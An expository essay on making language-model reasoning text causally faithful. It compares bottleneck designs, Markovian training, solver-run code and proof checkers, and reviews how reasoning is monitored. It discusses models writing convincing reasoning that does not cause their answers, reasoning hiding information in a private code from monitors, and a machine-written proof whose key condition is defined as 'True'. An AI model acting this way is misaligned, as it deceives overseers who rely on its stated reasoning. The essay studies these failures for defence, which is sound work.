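# Whether a language model's reasoning can be made causally faithful by construction or only inspected afterwards

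## What it means for reasoning to cause an answer

A large language model is a program that continues a text. When a user asks a difficult question, most current models write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Researchers call this writing the chain of thought, and a plainer name is reasoning text.

People read a model's reasoning text to find out why it answered as it did. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that automated monitors also read the text and flag signs that a model intends to misbehave. The text explains an answer only to the extent that the answer depends on it, and a model can write an argument that looks sound but get its answer some other way. Reasoning is causally faithful when it produces the answer, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer accordingly.

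Some researchers build the system so that the answer can only come from the reasoning text. Others leave the system unchanged and run an audit, a test of whether the finished model's reasoning produced its answers. Both groups need to define exactly what it means for a text to cause an answer, and that depends on how these models generate text.

### How a transformer writes

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words such as "ing". *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes how the model estimates a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The surrounding program picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The question, reasoning and answer are all parts of this one sequence.

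Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds something to it. The vectors at each token position are called hidden states. Attention connects these positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described attention as moving information, because an attention unit reads from the vector at one token and writes into the vector at another. To determine where to read, the model computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for every position it may use. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight, but the model can still read from every earlier position.

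So when an ordinary model comes to write its answer, the question is still in view, word for word, alongside the reasoning. In symbols, with q for the question, r for the reasoning text and a for the answer, the model generates text and answer with probability

p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) · p(a | q, r).

The last factor still contains q. If the reasoning were faithful as *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines it, that factor would reduce to p(a | r), and the question would affect the answer only through the reasoning text.

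### The graph and its shortcut

A causal graph puts the same thing in a picture. An arrow means that one thing helps to produce another.

```
question (Q) ───> reasoning text (R) ───> answer (A)
      │                                      ▲
      └────────────── shortcut ──────────────┘
```

A question can influence a model's answer through the reasoning text or through a shortcut that bypasses it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name the relevant causal structures in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*. In a causal chain, the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. In a common cause structure, the question separately produces the reasoning and the answer, with no arrow between those two. A full connection includes all of these arrows. An ordinary transformer allows a full connection but may behave like any of the smaller graphs on a given task, so its architecture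 alone doesn't determine which graph describes its behavior.

The single shortcut arrow is also a simplification, because information about the question can reach the answer indirectly. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, cut the attention from the last position to the question at every layer. The question's content still reached the last position, because earlier layers had copied it into the hidden states of the tokens in between. Reasoning text also sits between the question and the answer. Its hidden states are computed with access to the question, so they can hold facts about the question that the words don't state. Wang and colleagues count information that travels this way as part of the reasoning route. If reasoning text means only the words, which are all that a human reader sees, this route is an indirect shortcut.

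### Plausible, faithful, and three quantities

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, a reader cannot tell whether reasoning caused an answer by judging how good it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model, such as one shown to a judge with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also wanted tests of faithfulness to exclude human opinion, since a person who could tell by looking how the model worked would not need the explanation.

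What can replace opinion? Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, proposed three properties, two of which come from information theory.

**Sufficiency** means that the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer. The conditional entropy H(A|R) measures this uncertainty as the average number of bits that someone who has read the text still needs to identify the answer. It is zero when the text completely determines the answer.

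**Completeness** asks whether the question tells that reader anything more about the answer. The measure is the conditional mutual information

I(Q;A|R) = H(A|R) − H(A|Q,R),

the drop in uncertainty when the reader also gets to see the question. Zero means that the question adds nothing.

**Necessity** means that changing or removing the text changes the answer. Testing it requires an intervention, which causal theorists write as do(R = r′): the text in a run of the model is replaced with r′, everything else is left alone, and the model goes on to answer. Selecting runs in which the model happened to write r′ is not equivalent, because those runs probably began from different questions, which may account for the different answers. Bao and colleagues measure the result as an average treatment effect, which is the mean outcome (for example, whether the answer is correct) with the intervention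 minus the mean outcome without it.

Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, which is slightly too strong for the definitions as written. I(Q;A|R) can never exceed H(A|R), so a text that fully determines the answer is automatically complete. Otherwise, the properties can occur separately. If a machine answers by tossing a coin, its text is complete because the question carries no information about the toss, but the text is useless for predicting the answer. Another machine might write down a random bit, then answer with that bit if the question contains a 0 and with the opposite bit if it contains a 1. Its text is necessary, because flipping the written bit always flips the answer, but it is neither sufficient nor complete.

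### Three toy machines

A case small enough to work out by hand shows how sufficiency and completeness can mislead. Suppose that every question is the same except for a hint, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and that the answer is also 0 or 1. All three machines below always give the hint as their answer.

The *silent machine* writes "I considered the options carefully" whatever the hint is, and copies its answer from the prompt. The *relay machine* correctly writes "the hint is 0" or "the hint is 1", and copies its answer from what it wrote. The *parallel machine* writes the same sentences as the relay machine, but copies its answer from the prompt.

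The silent machine always writes the same text, so reading it reveals nothing about the answer, and H(A|R) = 1 bit. Seeing the question as well removes all of that uncertainty, so I(Q;A|R) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The relay machine's text reveals the answer, so H(A|R) = 0. The question can then add no information about the answer, so I(Q;A|R) = 0. By the same calculation, both quantities are 0 for the parallel machine.

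| Machine | Source of the answer | H(A\|R) | I(Q;A\|R) | Answer after someone writes the opposite hint into the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | prompt | 1 bit | 1 bit | unchanged |
| Relay | text | 0 | 0 | flips |
| Parallel | prompt | 0 | 0 | unchanged |

Half of each machine's transcripts have hint 0, text 0 and answer 0, and the other half have hint 1, text 1 and answer 1. Because the relay and parallel machines have the same joint distribution, no statistic computed from their transcripts can distinguish them, however many runs we collect. Intervening on the text can. If we give each machine hint 0 and change its text to "the hint is 1", the relay machine answers 1 and the parallel machine answers 0. If a run scores 1 when the answer matches the hint in the prompt and 0 otherwise, the average treatment effect of this edit is −1 for the relay machine and 0 for the parallel machine.

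The parallel machine gets a perfect score for completeness even though its answers come entirely by the shortcut. Its text already reveals the hint, so a reader who then looks at the question learns nothing new. If the hint and the text are instead set by two separate coin tosses, I(Q;A|R) rises to 1 bit for the parallel machine and stays at 0 for the relay machine. On ordinary transcripts, a high I(Q;A|R) is therefore good evidence of a shortcut, while a low value is weak evidence that there is none.

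The parallel machine's text is true, and the shortcut does no harm on ordinary runs. But the machine's answers don't depend on its text, so it could stop mentioning the hint, and thus become the silent machine, without any answer changing. The relay machine can only follow a hint that appears in its text.

Training data can also fail to determine which of these mechanisms a real network learns. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, with one written step between problem and solution, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. A network could fit error-free examples perfectly by computing the solution from either the middle step or the original problem. The study therefore defines the two kinds of reasoning over every pairing of problem and middle step, including contradictory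 ones. In "stepwise" reasoning, the solution always follows the middle step, as in the relay machine. In "skip-step" reasoning, it always follows the problem, as in the parallel machine. The kind a network learned depended partly on how noisy its training examples were.

### Two links

Reasoning can pass all three tests and still give a false account of how the answer was produced. Suppose the relay machine copies the hint, writes "a careful calculation gives 1", and then takes its answer from that sentence. The machine did no calculation, but the text passes because changing the 1 to a 0 flips the answer, and H(A|R) and I(Q;A|R) are both zero.

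The text-to-answer link is the dependence of the answer on the reasoning text. The computation-to-text link is the dependence of the reasoning text on the internal computation that settled the answer. In the altered relay machine, the text-to-answer link is perfect. The computation-to-text link holds for the digit, which comes from the copied hint, but fails for the explanation given for the digit. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) edit single reasoning steps and observe what happens to the answer. They claim results only for the text-to-answer link, and treat whether the text reflects the model's internal computation as a separate and more demanding question.

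Even for the text-to-answer link, some interventions establish more than others. If a tester garbles a step and the answer gets worse, the tokens mattered somehow, but perhaps only because garbled input disrupts the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Each step has a counterfactual version that implies a specific different answer. The tester transplants that version's internal activations into the original run, and the test succeeds only if the answer changes to the predicted one. This comes closer to testing the "accordingly" in the definition of causal faithfulness.

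### Building it in or checking it afterwards

The choice between designing for faithfulness and testing for it is older than reasoning text. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) criticized the practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argued that the explanation cannot be wholly accurate, because it would then equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. As with the parallel machine, an explanation can also match most of a model's outputs while giving the wrong causes. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history may never use race, but because race correlates with both, an explanation that cites race can reproduce most of the predictions. Rudin's remedy was to use models simple enough to serve as their own explanations.

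Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) criticised both approaches in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. Researchers keep proposing ways to explain models afterwards, and others keep showing that the explanations are unfaithful. Models described as interpretable by design usually constrain only one part of the network. Attention weights, for example, show which internal vectors a model drew on, but an opaque component may already have mixed many words into each vector. Madsen and colleagues suggested three alternatives: train a model so that an explanation method becomes faithful to it, design a model so that faithfulness is easy to measure, or have the model explain itself. They thought self-explanation was dangerous without solid evidence of faithfulness.

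Rudin's argument about accuracy concerns a second model fitted afterwards, so it does not apply directly to reasoning text. A language model writes its reasoning before the answer and can use it to produce that answer, so the text can be part of the computation rather than an approximation. The warning from Madsen and colleagues about partly constrained models still applies.

An earlier text classifier illustrates a built-in guarantee. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which one component selects a snippet from a document and a separate component classifies the document from the snippet alone. However complicated or opaque the classifier is, it cannot use words outside the snippet.

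For reasoning text, "by construction" means that the system's structure guarantees the property whatever its trained weights are. Write θ for the weights. The promise is that for every θ, every pair of questions q and q′, every text r and every answer a,

p_θ(a | q, r) = p_θ(a | q′, r).

If a model is faithful by construction, changing the question while holding the reasoning text fixed cannot change the answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026), which proposes an auditing method, treats the question and the weights as outside inputs to the causal graph. In these terms, a guarantee by construction holds for every question and every setting of the weights. A trained tendency belongs to one setting of the weights, holds approximately, and may fail on questions unlike those in training. An audit covers one setting of the weights and only the questions tested. If 300 randomly drawn tests find no failure,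 the tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% on questions drawn the same way, but has learned little about other questions. Jacovi and Goldberg noted that one counterexample refutes a claim of faithfulness, while a proof might require checking every possible input, so they concluded that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree. They also held that a claim of built-in interpretability needs testing like any other. For example, a design might block attention to the question but keep hidden states that carry information about it, so the question could still affect the answer.

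The structure also guarantees less than it may seem to. A system whose answering part always prints 0 satisfies the equation, even though its reasoning text has no effect on the answer. The structure does ensure that I(Q;A) ≤ I(R;A), so if the answers carry one bit of information about the question, the text must carry at least one bit about the answer. The inequality does not restrict which words carry that bit, or require them to mean what a reader takes them to mean. It also does not apply to the component that produced the text. Jain and colleagues' guarantee covered only the classifier, and why the other component chose a particular snippet remained as opaque as before.

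## The case for answering from the written reasoning alone

Training on correct answers rewards a model equally whether it uses its written reasoning to reach the answer or takes a shortcut that bypasses the text. A reasoning bottleneck removes the shortcut by splitting the system in two. One part reads the question and writes the reasoning, and the other has to answer from that text alone.

If the part of the model that answers receives only the written reasoning and never the question, no training can teach it to bypass that reasoning, whatever the reward or data. This is because training changes a network's weights, and weights can act only on the input the network receives. An engineer can check what the answering part receives by reading the few lines of code that assemble its input.

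### Choosing which words a classifier may read

The design comes from text classification. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) wanted a system that predicts ratings from beer reviews and shows which words each rating rests on. They used two neural networks. The first, now usually called the extractor, selects which words of the review to keep. The second, the predictor, receives only those words and estimates the reviewer's rating of, for example, the beer's smell.

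Write z_t = 1 if the extractor keeps word t and z_t = 0 if it drops it. The cost of a selection is

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|.

The first term is small only if the kept words are enough to predict the rating. The second increases with the number of words kept. The third increases with each switch between keeping and dropping, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. The extractor is trained only on this loss, without labels showing which words to keep.

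The extractor either keeps a word or drops it, which makes it hard to train. Neural networks normally learn through small adjustments to each weight in the direction that lowers the error, and this requires the error to vary smoothly with the weights. Lei and colleagues had the extractor produce probabilities, sampled selections from them, and adjusted the weights to raise the probability of selections that scored well. This technique, REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things out and receiving a score.

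The test set was about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. Of the words that the extractor kept for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, and the extractor kept only 7% to 14% of the text. A network that ranked words by attention weight reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% with similar amounts of text. Beers that smell good also tend to get high marks for looks, so a predictor could do quite well on smell from words about appearance. The bottleneck doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the rating comes from the kept words. The researchers therefore chose training reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

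### FRESH

Jain and colleagues kept the two parts but trained them separately, because the sampling in joint training made results erratic. Their system, FRESH, works in three steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full documents, and use it only to score how important each word is. The scores can come from attention weights or from gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word.
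2. Turn the scores into a snippet, either by keeping the k highest-scoring words or by keeping the run of k consecutive words with the highest total.
3. Train a separate classifier on the snippets alone, and let only this one make predictions.

The scores may poorly explain the first classifier's predictions, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because FRESH discards those predictions. "By construction" here means only that the final classifier, however complex, receives no document text except the snippet.

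The scores below compare FRESH with a classifier that reads the full text and with the jointly trained system of Lei and colleagues. They are macro F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight, from whichever way of cutting snippets scored better in each case.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | .90 | .81 | .74 |
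| News topics | 20% | .94 | .91 | .92 |
| Findings of medical trials | 10% | .73 | .68 | .53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | .95 | .94 | .87 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | .68 | .67 | .64 |

FRESH was also more consistent across five random starts, scoring between .80 and .82 on single sentences while joint training ranged from .47 to .84. FRESH lost most on those sentences, which average 17 words, so a fifth of one is three or four words. On the medical and reading tasks, the models could read the full query, and only the document had to pass through the bottleneck. That makes those two tasks easier than answering from a model's own reasoning without seeing the question.

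Jain and colleagues also had people do the classifier's task. Annotators given FRESH's consecutive snippets judged 92% of film reviews and 69% of the reading items correctly, compared with 84% and 65% for random passages of the same length. FRESH therefore guarantees which text the classifier used, but that text may be only slightly better than a random passage as a reason for the verdict.

How much accuracy this design loses depends on the task. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) had a model judge each sentence of a document separately and then answer from the one it was most confident about. When checking claims against Wikipedia, it was 90.1% accurate, compared with 90.2% for a model that read the whole document. On film reviews it was only 60.6% accurate, compared with 90.1%, because reviews often mix praise and complaint, and a single sentence may not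 match the overall verdict. Training on sentences that people had marked as relevant raised this to 85.8%. Glockner and colleagues noted that the design guarantees only which sentence the model used, since the model may ignore some of the words in it.

The structural guarantee also holds on unfamiliar text, but accuracy may not. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained such systems on one kind of review and tested them on another. Over five runs of each model, FRESH showed no significant difference from a full-text model in 5 of 12 pairings. HardKuma, a jointly trained relative of Lei and colleagues' system, did so in 9 of 12, though it was compared with a weaker full-text model. With the scoring method that worked best in most cases, FRESH trained on Yelp reviews scored 59.3 on sentences from film reviews, compared with 86.8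 for the full-text model.

### When the reasons have to be written

A snippet from a document can't fully support an answer that depends on a step missing from the document. Many questions need such a step, so one part of the system has to generate the reasons instead of extracting them. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested answering from the generated reasons alone on such questions and concluded that the method was poorly suited to them.

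One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and offers "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" as answers. The human-written explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This helps if the model can also see the question, but a model that receives only the explanation and the three options doesn't know what the options are answers to.

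To measure how much hiding the question lowers accuracy, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model on human explanations alone and another on explanations plus questions. Without the question, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 84.8% on common-sense questions with three options, and from 80.8% to 68.6% on those with five. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it fell only from 98.7% to 97.7%, probably because the people who wrote those explanations had instructions to make them self-contained.

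Model-written explanations lowered the answering model's accuracy. On the three-option questions, accuracy fell to 53.5% when a separately trained network wrote the explanations, and it was 62.0% when the network writing them had also learned to answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that a faithful-by-construction pipeline is not ideal for reasoning tasks.

A defender of the bottleneck can accept these numbers and blame the training. The writing network learned to imitate explanations that people wrote for readers who knew the question, and it got no feedback on whether the answering network succeeded. The defender could argue that, with such feedback, it would soon learn to include the question.

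### Markovian training

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) supply that feedback in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. The paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to build the bottleneck into a language model that reasons in ordinary prose. In probability theory, a process is "Markovian" if its next step depends only on its present state, which here is the reasoning text.

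With q, r and a as before, the system generates text and answer with probability

p(r, a | q) = u(r | q) · π(a | r).

The last factor no longer contains q. The writer u and the answerer π are the same transformer with the same weights θ, run twice. The first run receives the question and an instruction to work through the problem in a fixed number of tokens. The second run receives only the text from the first. It computes all its hidden states afresh from that text, so no hidden state computed with the question in the input can reach the answer. Masking the question within a single run gives a weaker separation because the answer can still draw on such hidden states. The guarantee holds only if the model is run in this two-step way, since the same trained weights act as an ordinary model when the question is left in the input.

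**The reward.** For each question Viteri and colleagues also keep a frozen copy of the original model, which writes its own text r′ and is then scored in the same way. The reward is

R = ln π_θ(a | r) − ln π′(a | r′),

where a is the correct answer and π′ is the frozen copy. Suppose the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 after reading its own text, and the frozen copy gives it 0.1. The reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = ln 8, or about 2.1. A text earns reward only by making the correct answer more probable to a reader who has nothing else to go on. Viteri and colleagues call such a text informative.

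**Why reinforcement learning.** Between the two runs the model picks definite tokens, and error signals cannot flow back through a pick, just as they could not flow back through the choice of words in a beer review. The model therefore has to try out texts and learn from their scores. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is the average over sampled texts of

R · ∇ ln u_θ(r | q) + ∇ ln π_θ(a | r).

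The first term makes high-reward texts more likely. The second makes the model better at deriving the correct answer from the texts it writes. The second term appears because the same weights produce the text and score the answer.

In practice, the model writes several texts for the same question. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each text's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a method adapted from the GRPO algorithm. Since all texts in the group share one baseline score, subtracting the mean cancels it. In this version of the training, the baseline therefore measures progress but doesn't affect the training, which depends on how the model's attempts compare with each other.

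A model rewarded for writing reasoning that makes the answer easy to predict could invent a private code, in which odd strings of words stand for answers. To discourage this, the training adds a penalty of 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained writer, u_θ, and a frozen copy of the original model, u′. This divergence is the average of ln u_θ(r | q) − ln u′(r | q) over texts r that the trained writer produces for a question q, and it grows when the original model would have found those texts improbable. Together, the reward and the penalty favour texts that look ordinary to the original model and make the answer easy to predict. The penalty only discourages a private code, whereas removing the question ensures that the answer is predicted from the written reasoning alone.

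The reasoning text is capped at 100 tokens for school word problems, 150 for long additions, and only 50 for some tasks. In one experiment, the model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article and must predict the next 100 from at most 50 tokens of reasoning text. The whole continuation cannot fit in that space, so the model has to compress. The cap is much looser for question answering, because an answer takes a few tokens and many questions would fit into the text word for word. For those tasks, Viteri and colleagues argue instead that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it cannot finish a hard problem while reading it and needs the extra tokens to work in. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) makes the same point by looking at the part that answers, which is a single shallow pass and so leaves all the step-by-step work to the text, though this does not require the text to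 be readable.

Training did change what Llama 3.1 8B wrote. Before training, the model tended to list the numbers in a long sum and then state a wrong total. Afterwards it wrote "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83." and so on, up to the correct total of 761. When asked to compress the opening of an article on cell death, the trained model restated the definition, while the original commented on the article's formal style.

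### What the bottleneck costs

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second Llama model with the same settings, except that the question stayed in its context when it answered. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the half-width of the confidence interval.

| Task | Untrained | Answers from text alone | Answers from question and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 19.6 | 57.1 ± 2.7 | 63.3 ± 2.6 |
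| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 ± 4.6 | 78.6 ± 4.7 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 ± 2.5 | 68.7 ± 2.3 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 ± 5.6 | 43.3 ± 5.6 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 ± 1.9 | 97.0 ± 2.4 |

The gap averages 3.6 points but varies by task. The two models are level, within the margin of error, on science, short word problems and addition. The bottleneck lowers the score by 6 points on GSM8K and by 13 on MMLU.

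The large gains over the untrained model deserve less weight. The untrained model scored below 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing among the four options would get. It seems to have been failing at the set-up as much as at the questions. On one GSM8K problem it hit the length cap before reaching an answer, and learning to finish within the cap must account for part of the improvement.

That problem also shows how a bottleneck can reduce accuracy. The largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the question is how much more it weighs. The untrained model's text stops at the equation 10x = 120, where x is the weight of the smallest frog. A reader who knows the question can finish from there and get 108, but a reader who sees only the text can work out that x is 12 without knowing that the question asks for the difference. The trained model's text ends with the statement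 that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more, so the reader needs nothing else.

In principle, a well-trained model that answers from its written reasoning alone could be as accurate as one that also sees the question. It could write the same text as the other model, work out the same answer while the question is still in view, and add that answer as a last line, provided the cap leaves room for it. Its answering part would then only have to copy the line. On MMLU, the model had 150 tokens for an answer that takes very few, so the 13-point loss probably occurred because training failed to find such texts.

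The results from other training methods support this reading. Without the second gradient term, the bottlenecked model reached 62.2% on GSM8K, about a point below the model that could consult the question. An unnormalised variant reached 62.8% on MMLU, closing more than half of the gap there, though no variant closed it entirely. These two scores are partly luck, because each is the best of several variants on its task, while the comparison model was trained in only one way. Another variant, which compared each reward with a running average of past ones, fell to 0% on both sets of word problems. On Wikipedia, the bottlenecked model predicted the text better than the model that could also read the preceding passage, with an average log-probability of −2.56 against −2.90. Seeing less text can hardly help in itself, so training alone can produce differences of this size.

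It is less clear why training should find good texts for some tasks and not for others. Wiegreffe and colleagues' results suggest that it depends on how naturally the text stands on its own. The last line of a running total contains the answer to a long addition, so the question is no longer needed. Exam questions on law or medicine may depend on the exact wording of the options, which a short discussion of the topic can easily leave out. But ARC-Challenge is also multiple-choice, and the bottleneck did not reduce performance there, so the format cannot be the whole explanation.

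Viteri and colleagues repeated the training with a smaller model, Qwen3 4B. Its accuracy rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge. On addition, where the same training took Llama to 98%, Qwen went only from 0.0% to 0.5%. They had no version of Qwen that could see the question when answering, so it is unknown whether or how much the bottleneck reduced that model's accuracy.

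### Damaged text and other readers

If the answer comes from the written reasoning, damaging that reasoning should make the answer worse. Viteri and colleagues deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, and cut text from the beginning or the end, at five levels from 20% to 100%. They did this for both models and compared the losses.

On Wikipedia, log-probability fell more for the bottlenecked model than for the other. The extra drop averaged 0.24 at the lightest level of damage and rose steadily to 0.98 at the heaviest. Part of this follows from the design, because deleting the whole text leaves the bottlenecked model with nothing left to predict from, while the other still has the original passage. The lighter levels are more informative because both models still have most of their text. Replacing digits made almost no difference, presumably because encyclopaedia prose contains few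 of them.

On question answering, the difference varied widely between datasets. Averaged over all kinds of damage, the bottlenecked model lost 25.0 percentage points more than the model that could see the question on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU. On GSM8K and MMLU, the model that could see the question lost nearly as much as the bottlenecked one when its text was damaged, so being able to use the question directly did little to protect it.

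Addition was the exception, with the bottlenecked model losing 1.5 points less than the model that could see the question. Replacing a fifth of the characters eliminated about half of the correct answers in both models, because one wrong digit makes every later total wrong. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the latter model may have done slightly worse because the intact numbers in the question contradicted the garbled sums. But the result may simply reflect that neither model could add fifteen numbers without writing the steps down. Both therefore depended completely on the text, and the bottleneck had no shortcut to remove.

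The other check was to give the text to different models. During training on GSM8K, Llama's texts became steadily more useful to Mistral and Phi-3.5 Mini, which come from other companies, and to GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. On Wikipedia, Mistral's notes helped Llama in the same way. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is too weak to decode a sophisticated private code, so the texts must carry their information in plain language.

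This is good evidence against the most basic worry, that the two runs of one model shared a code no other reader could use. It is weaker evidence that other models use the reasoning steps. The trained model's text for the frog problem states the answer in its last sentence, and the long addition ends with "The answer is 761." Such a sentence would help any reader, including GPT-2, even if the steps before it had not led to the answer. Testing whether other models use the steps would require removing the final statement and measuring how much of the benefit remained. Text that transfers well could also still carry information beyond its plain meaning.

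Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint makes the text sufficient for the answer, meaning that the answering part needs nothing else, but does not make the text mirror the model's internal computation. In Jia and colleagues' terms, the structure ensures completeness, because the question can add nothing once the text is fixed, but the reward is needed to make the text determine the answer.

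The part that writes the text is still an ordinary transformer with access to the question. It could settle on an answer while reading the question, then write a justification that happens to be correct. The answering part would follow that text faithfully. Viteri and colleagues think the penalty and the length caps make this unlikely in practice, but they don't claim full faithfulness. Their case is strongest for the long additions, where the model almost certainly cannot work out the total before it starts to write. When the model recognises the answer to an exam question at once, limiting how much it can compute while reading does little to stop it from settling on that answer before it writes.

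## The case for handing steps to programs or separate model calls

In Viteri and colleagues' bottleneck, a neural network still turns the reasoning text into an answer. The design controls which text the network receives but not what the network does with it. One remedy is to replace the network at this step with an ordinary program, written by people, whose rules anyone can look up. The reasoning text then has to be exact enough for a machine to run.

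### Reasoning that an interpreter runs

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with two stages. In the translation stage, a language model reads the question and writes a chain that mixes plain-English comments with code. In the problem-solving stage, an external solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs the chain and returns the answer. The code is Python for arithmetic, and other tasks use logic or planning languages.

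One of their examples asks how many cars are in a car park if there are 3 and 2 more arrive. The model splits this into smaller questions, notes which depend on which, and writes code for each. In outline, the chain looks like this:

```
# 1. How many cars are there at the beginning?
cars_at_start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive?
cars_arriving = 2
# 3. How many cars are there now? (depends on 1 and 2)
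answer = cars_at_start + cars_arriving
```

The interpreter skips the lines that begin with #, stores 3 and 2, adds them and returns 5. If the model misreads "arrive" as "leave" and puts a minus sign in the last line, the interpreter returns 1 just as reliably. In both cases the code produces the answer, and anyone can trace the number back through it. But the interpreter never receives the question, so it cannot detect that the code with the minus sign answers a different one.

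This is faithfulness by construction in the strict sense. Unlike the prose bottleneck, the code completely determines the answer, so H(A|R) is zero without the reward that Viteri and colleagues needed.

The guarantee covers only the code. In the main experiments, Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments to agree with the code, so the English comments are no more guaranteed to be faithful than ordinary reasoning text. The code can also leave out the reasoning. A model that worked out the sum while reading the question could write just `answer = 5`, and the interpreter would run it. Some of the factual questions come close to this. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes down the densities of pears and water from memory, and the program only compares them.

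Lyu and colleagues tested the design with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. These are accuracies in per cent when the model wrote one chain per question:

| Task | Ordinary reasoning text | Code run by a solver |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relations in a short story | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Plans for a kitchen robot | 86.4 | 89.3 |
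| StrategyQA (multi-step factual questions) | 72.5 | 63.0 |

On the word problems, accuracy fell by 50.8 points, to about 21.5%, when the model wrote the same kind of chain but had to state the result itself instead of running the code. With no reasoning at all, it scored 19.6%. Codex therefore cannot have been writing code to justify answers it already had, at least on most of these problems. This would be harder to rule out for a stronger model that can do the arithmetic unaided. On the robot plans, removing the solver raised accuracy by 2.9 points, probably because each action in the plan already corresponds to a line of the chain.

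StrategyQA was the exception in the table, partly because Codex often made syntax errors in the logic language. Among chains that led to correct answers, crowd workers judged more than 90% fully correct for word problems and robot plans, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA. Its questions are yes-or-no, so a bad program gets half of them right by luck. One chain reached the right answer about Karachi and Alexander the Great from the false premise that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

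Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage "is still opaque". *Logic-LM* (2023), which pairs a language model with logic solvers, describes its reasoning as guaranteed faithful as long as the model formulates the problem correctly. That condition ensures that the solver answers the question that was asked, but causal faithfulness doesn't depend on it, because a wrong formulation still produces the answer.

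### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checkers apply the same idea to mathematics. Lean is a language for writing definitions and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by fixed rules. According to Lean's language reference, the double tick beside a theorem means the kernel has accepted a proof of that statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

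A proof that passes the checker establishes the theorem whether the model had a good idea, tried thousands of dead ends or copied the argument from a book. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true therefore does not need to ask whether the model's reasoning was causally faithful. But the proof reveals little about how the model works or what it was aiming at, because a proof contains no record of the search that led to it.

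One example is the claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, that L. Alpöge released in November 2026. It consists of 175,187 machine-written files with no accompanying paper. A critic, Nielsen, pointed out that one condition in the files, which should express a fact about geometry, is defined as "True", so anything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the files contain no proof.

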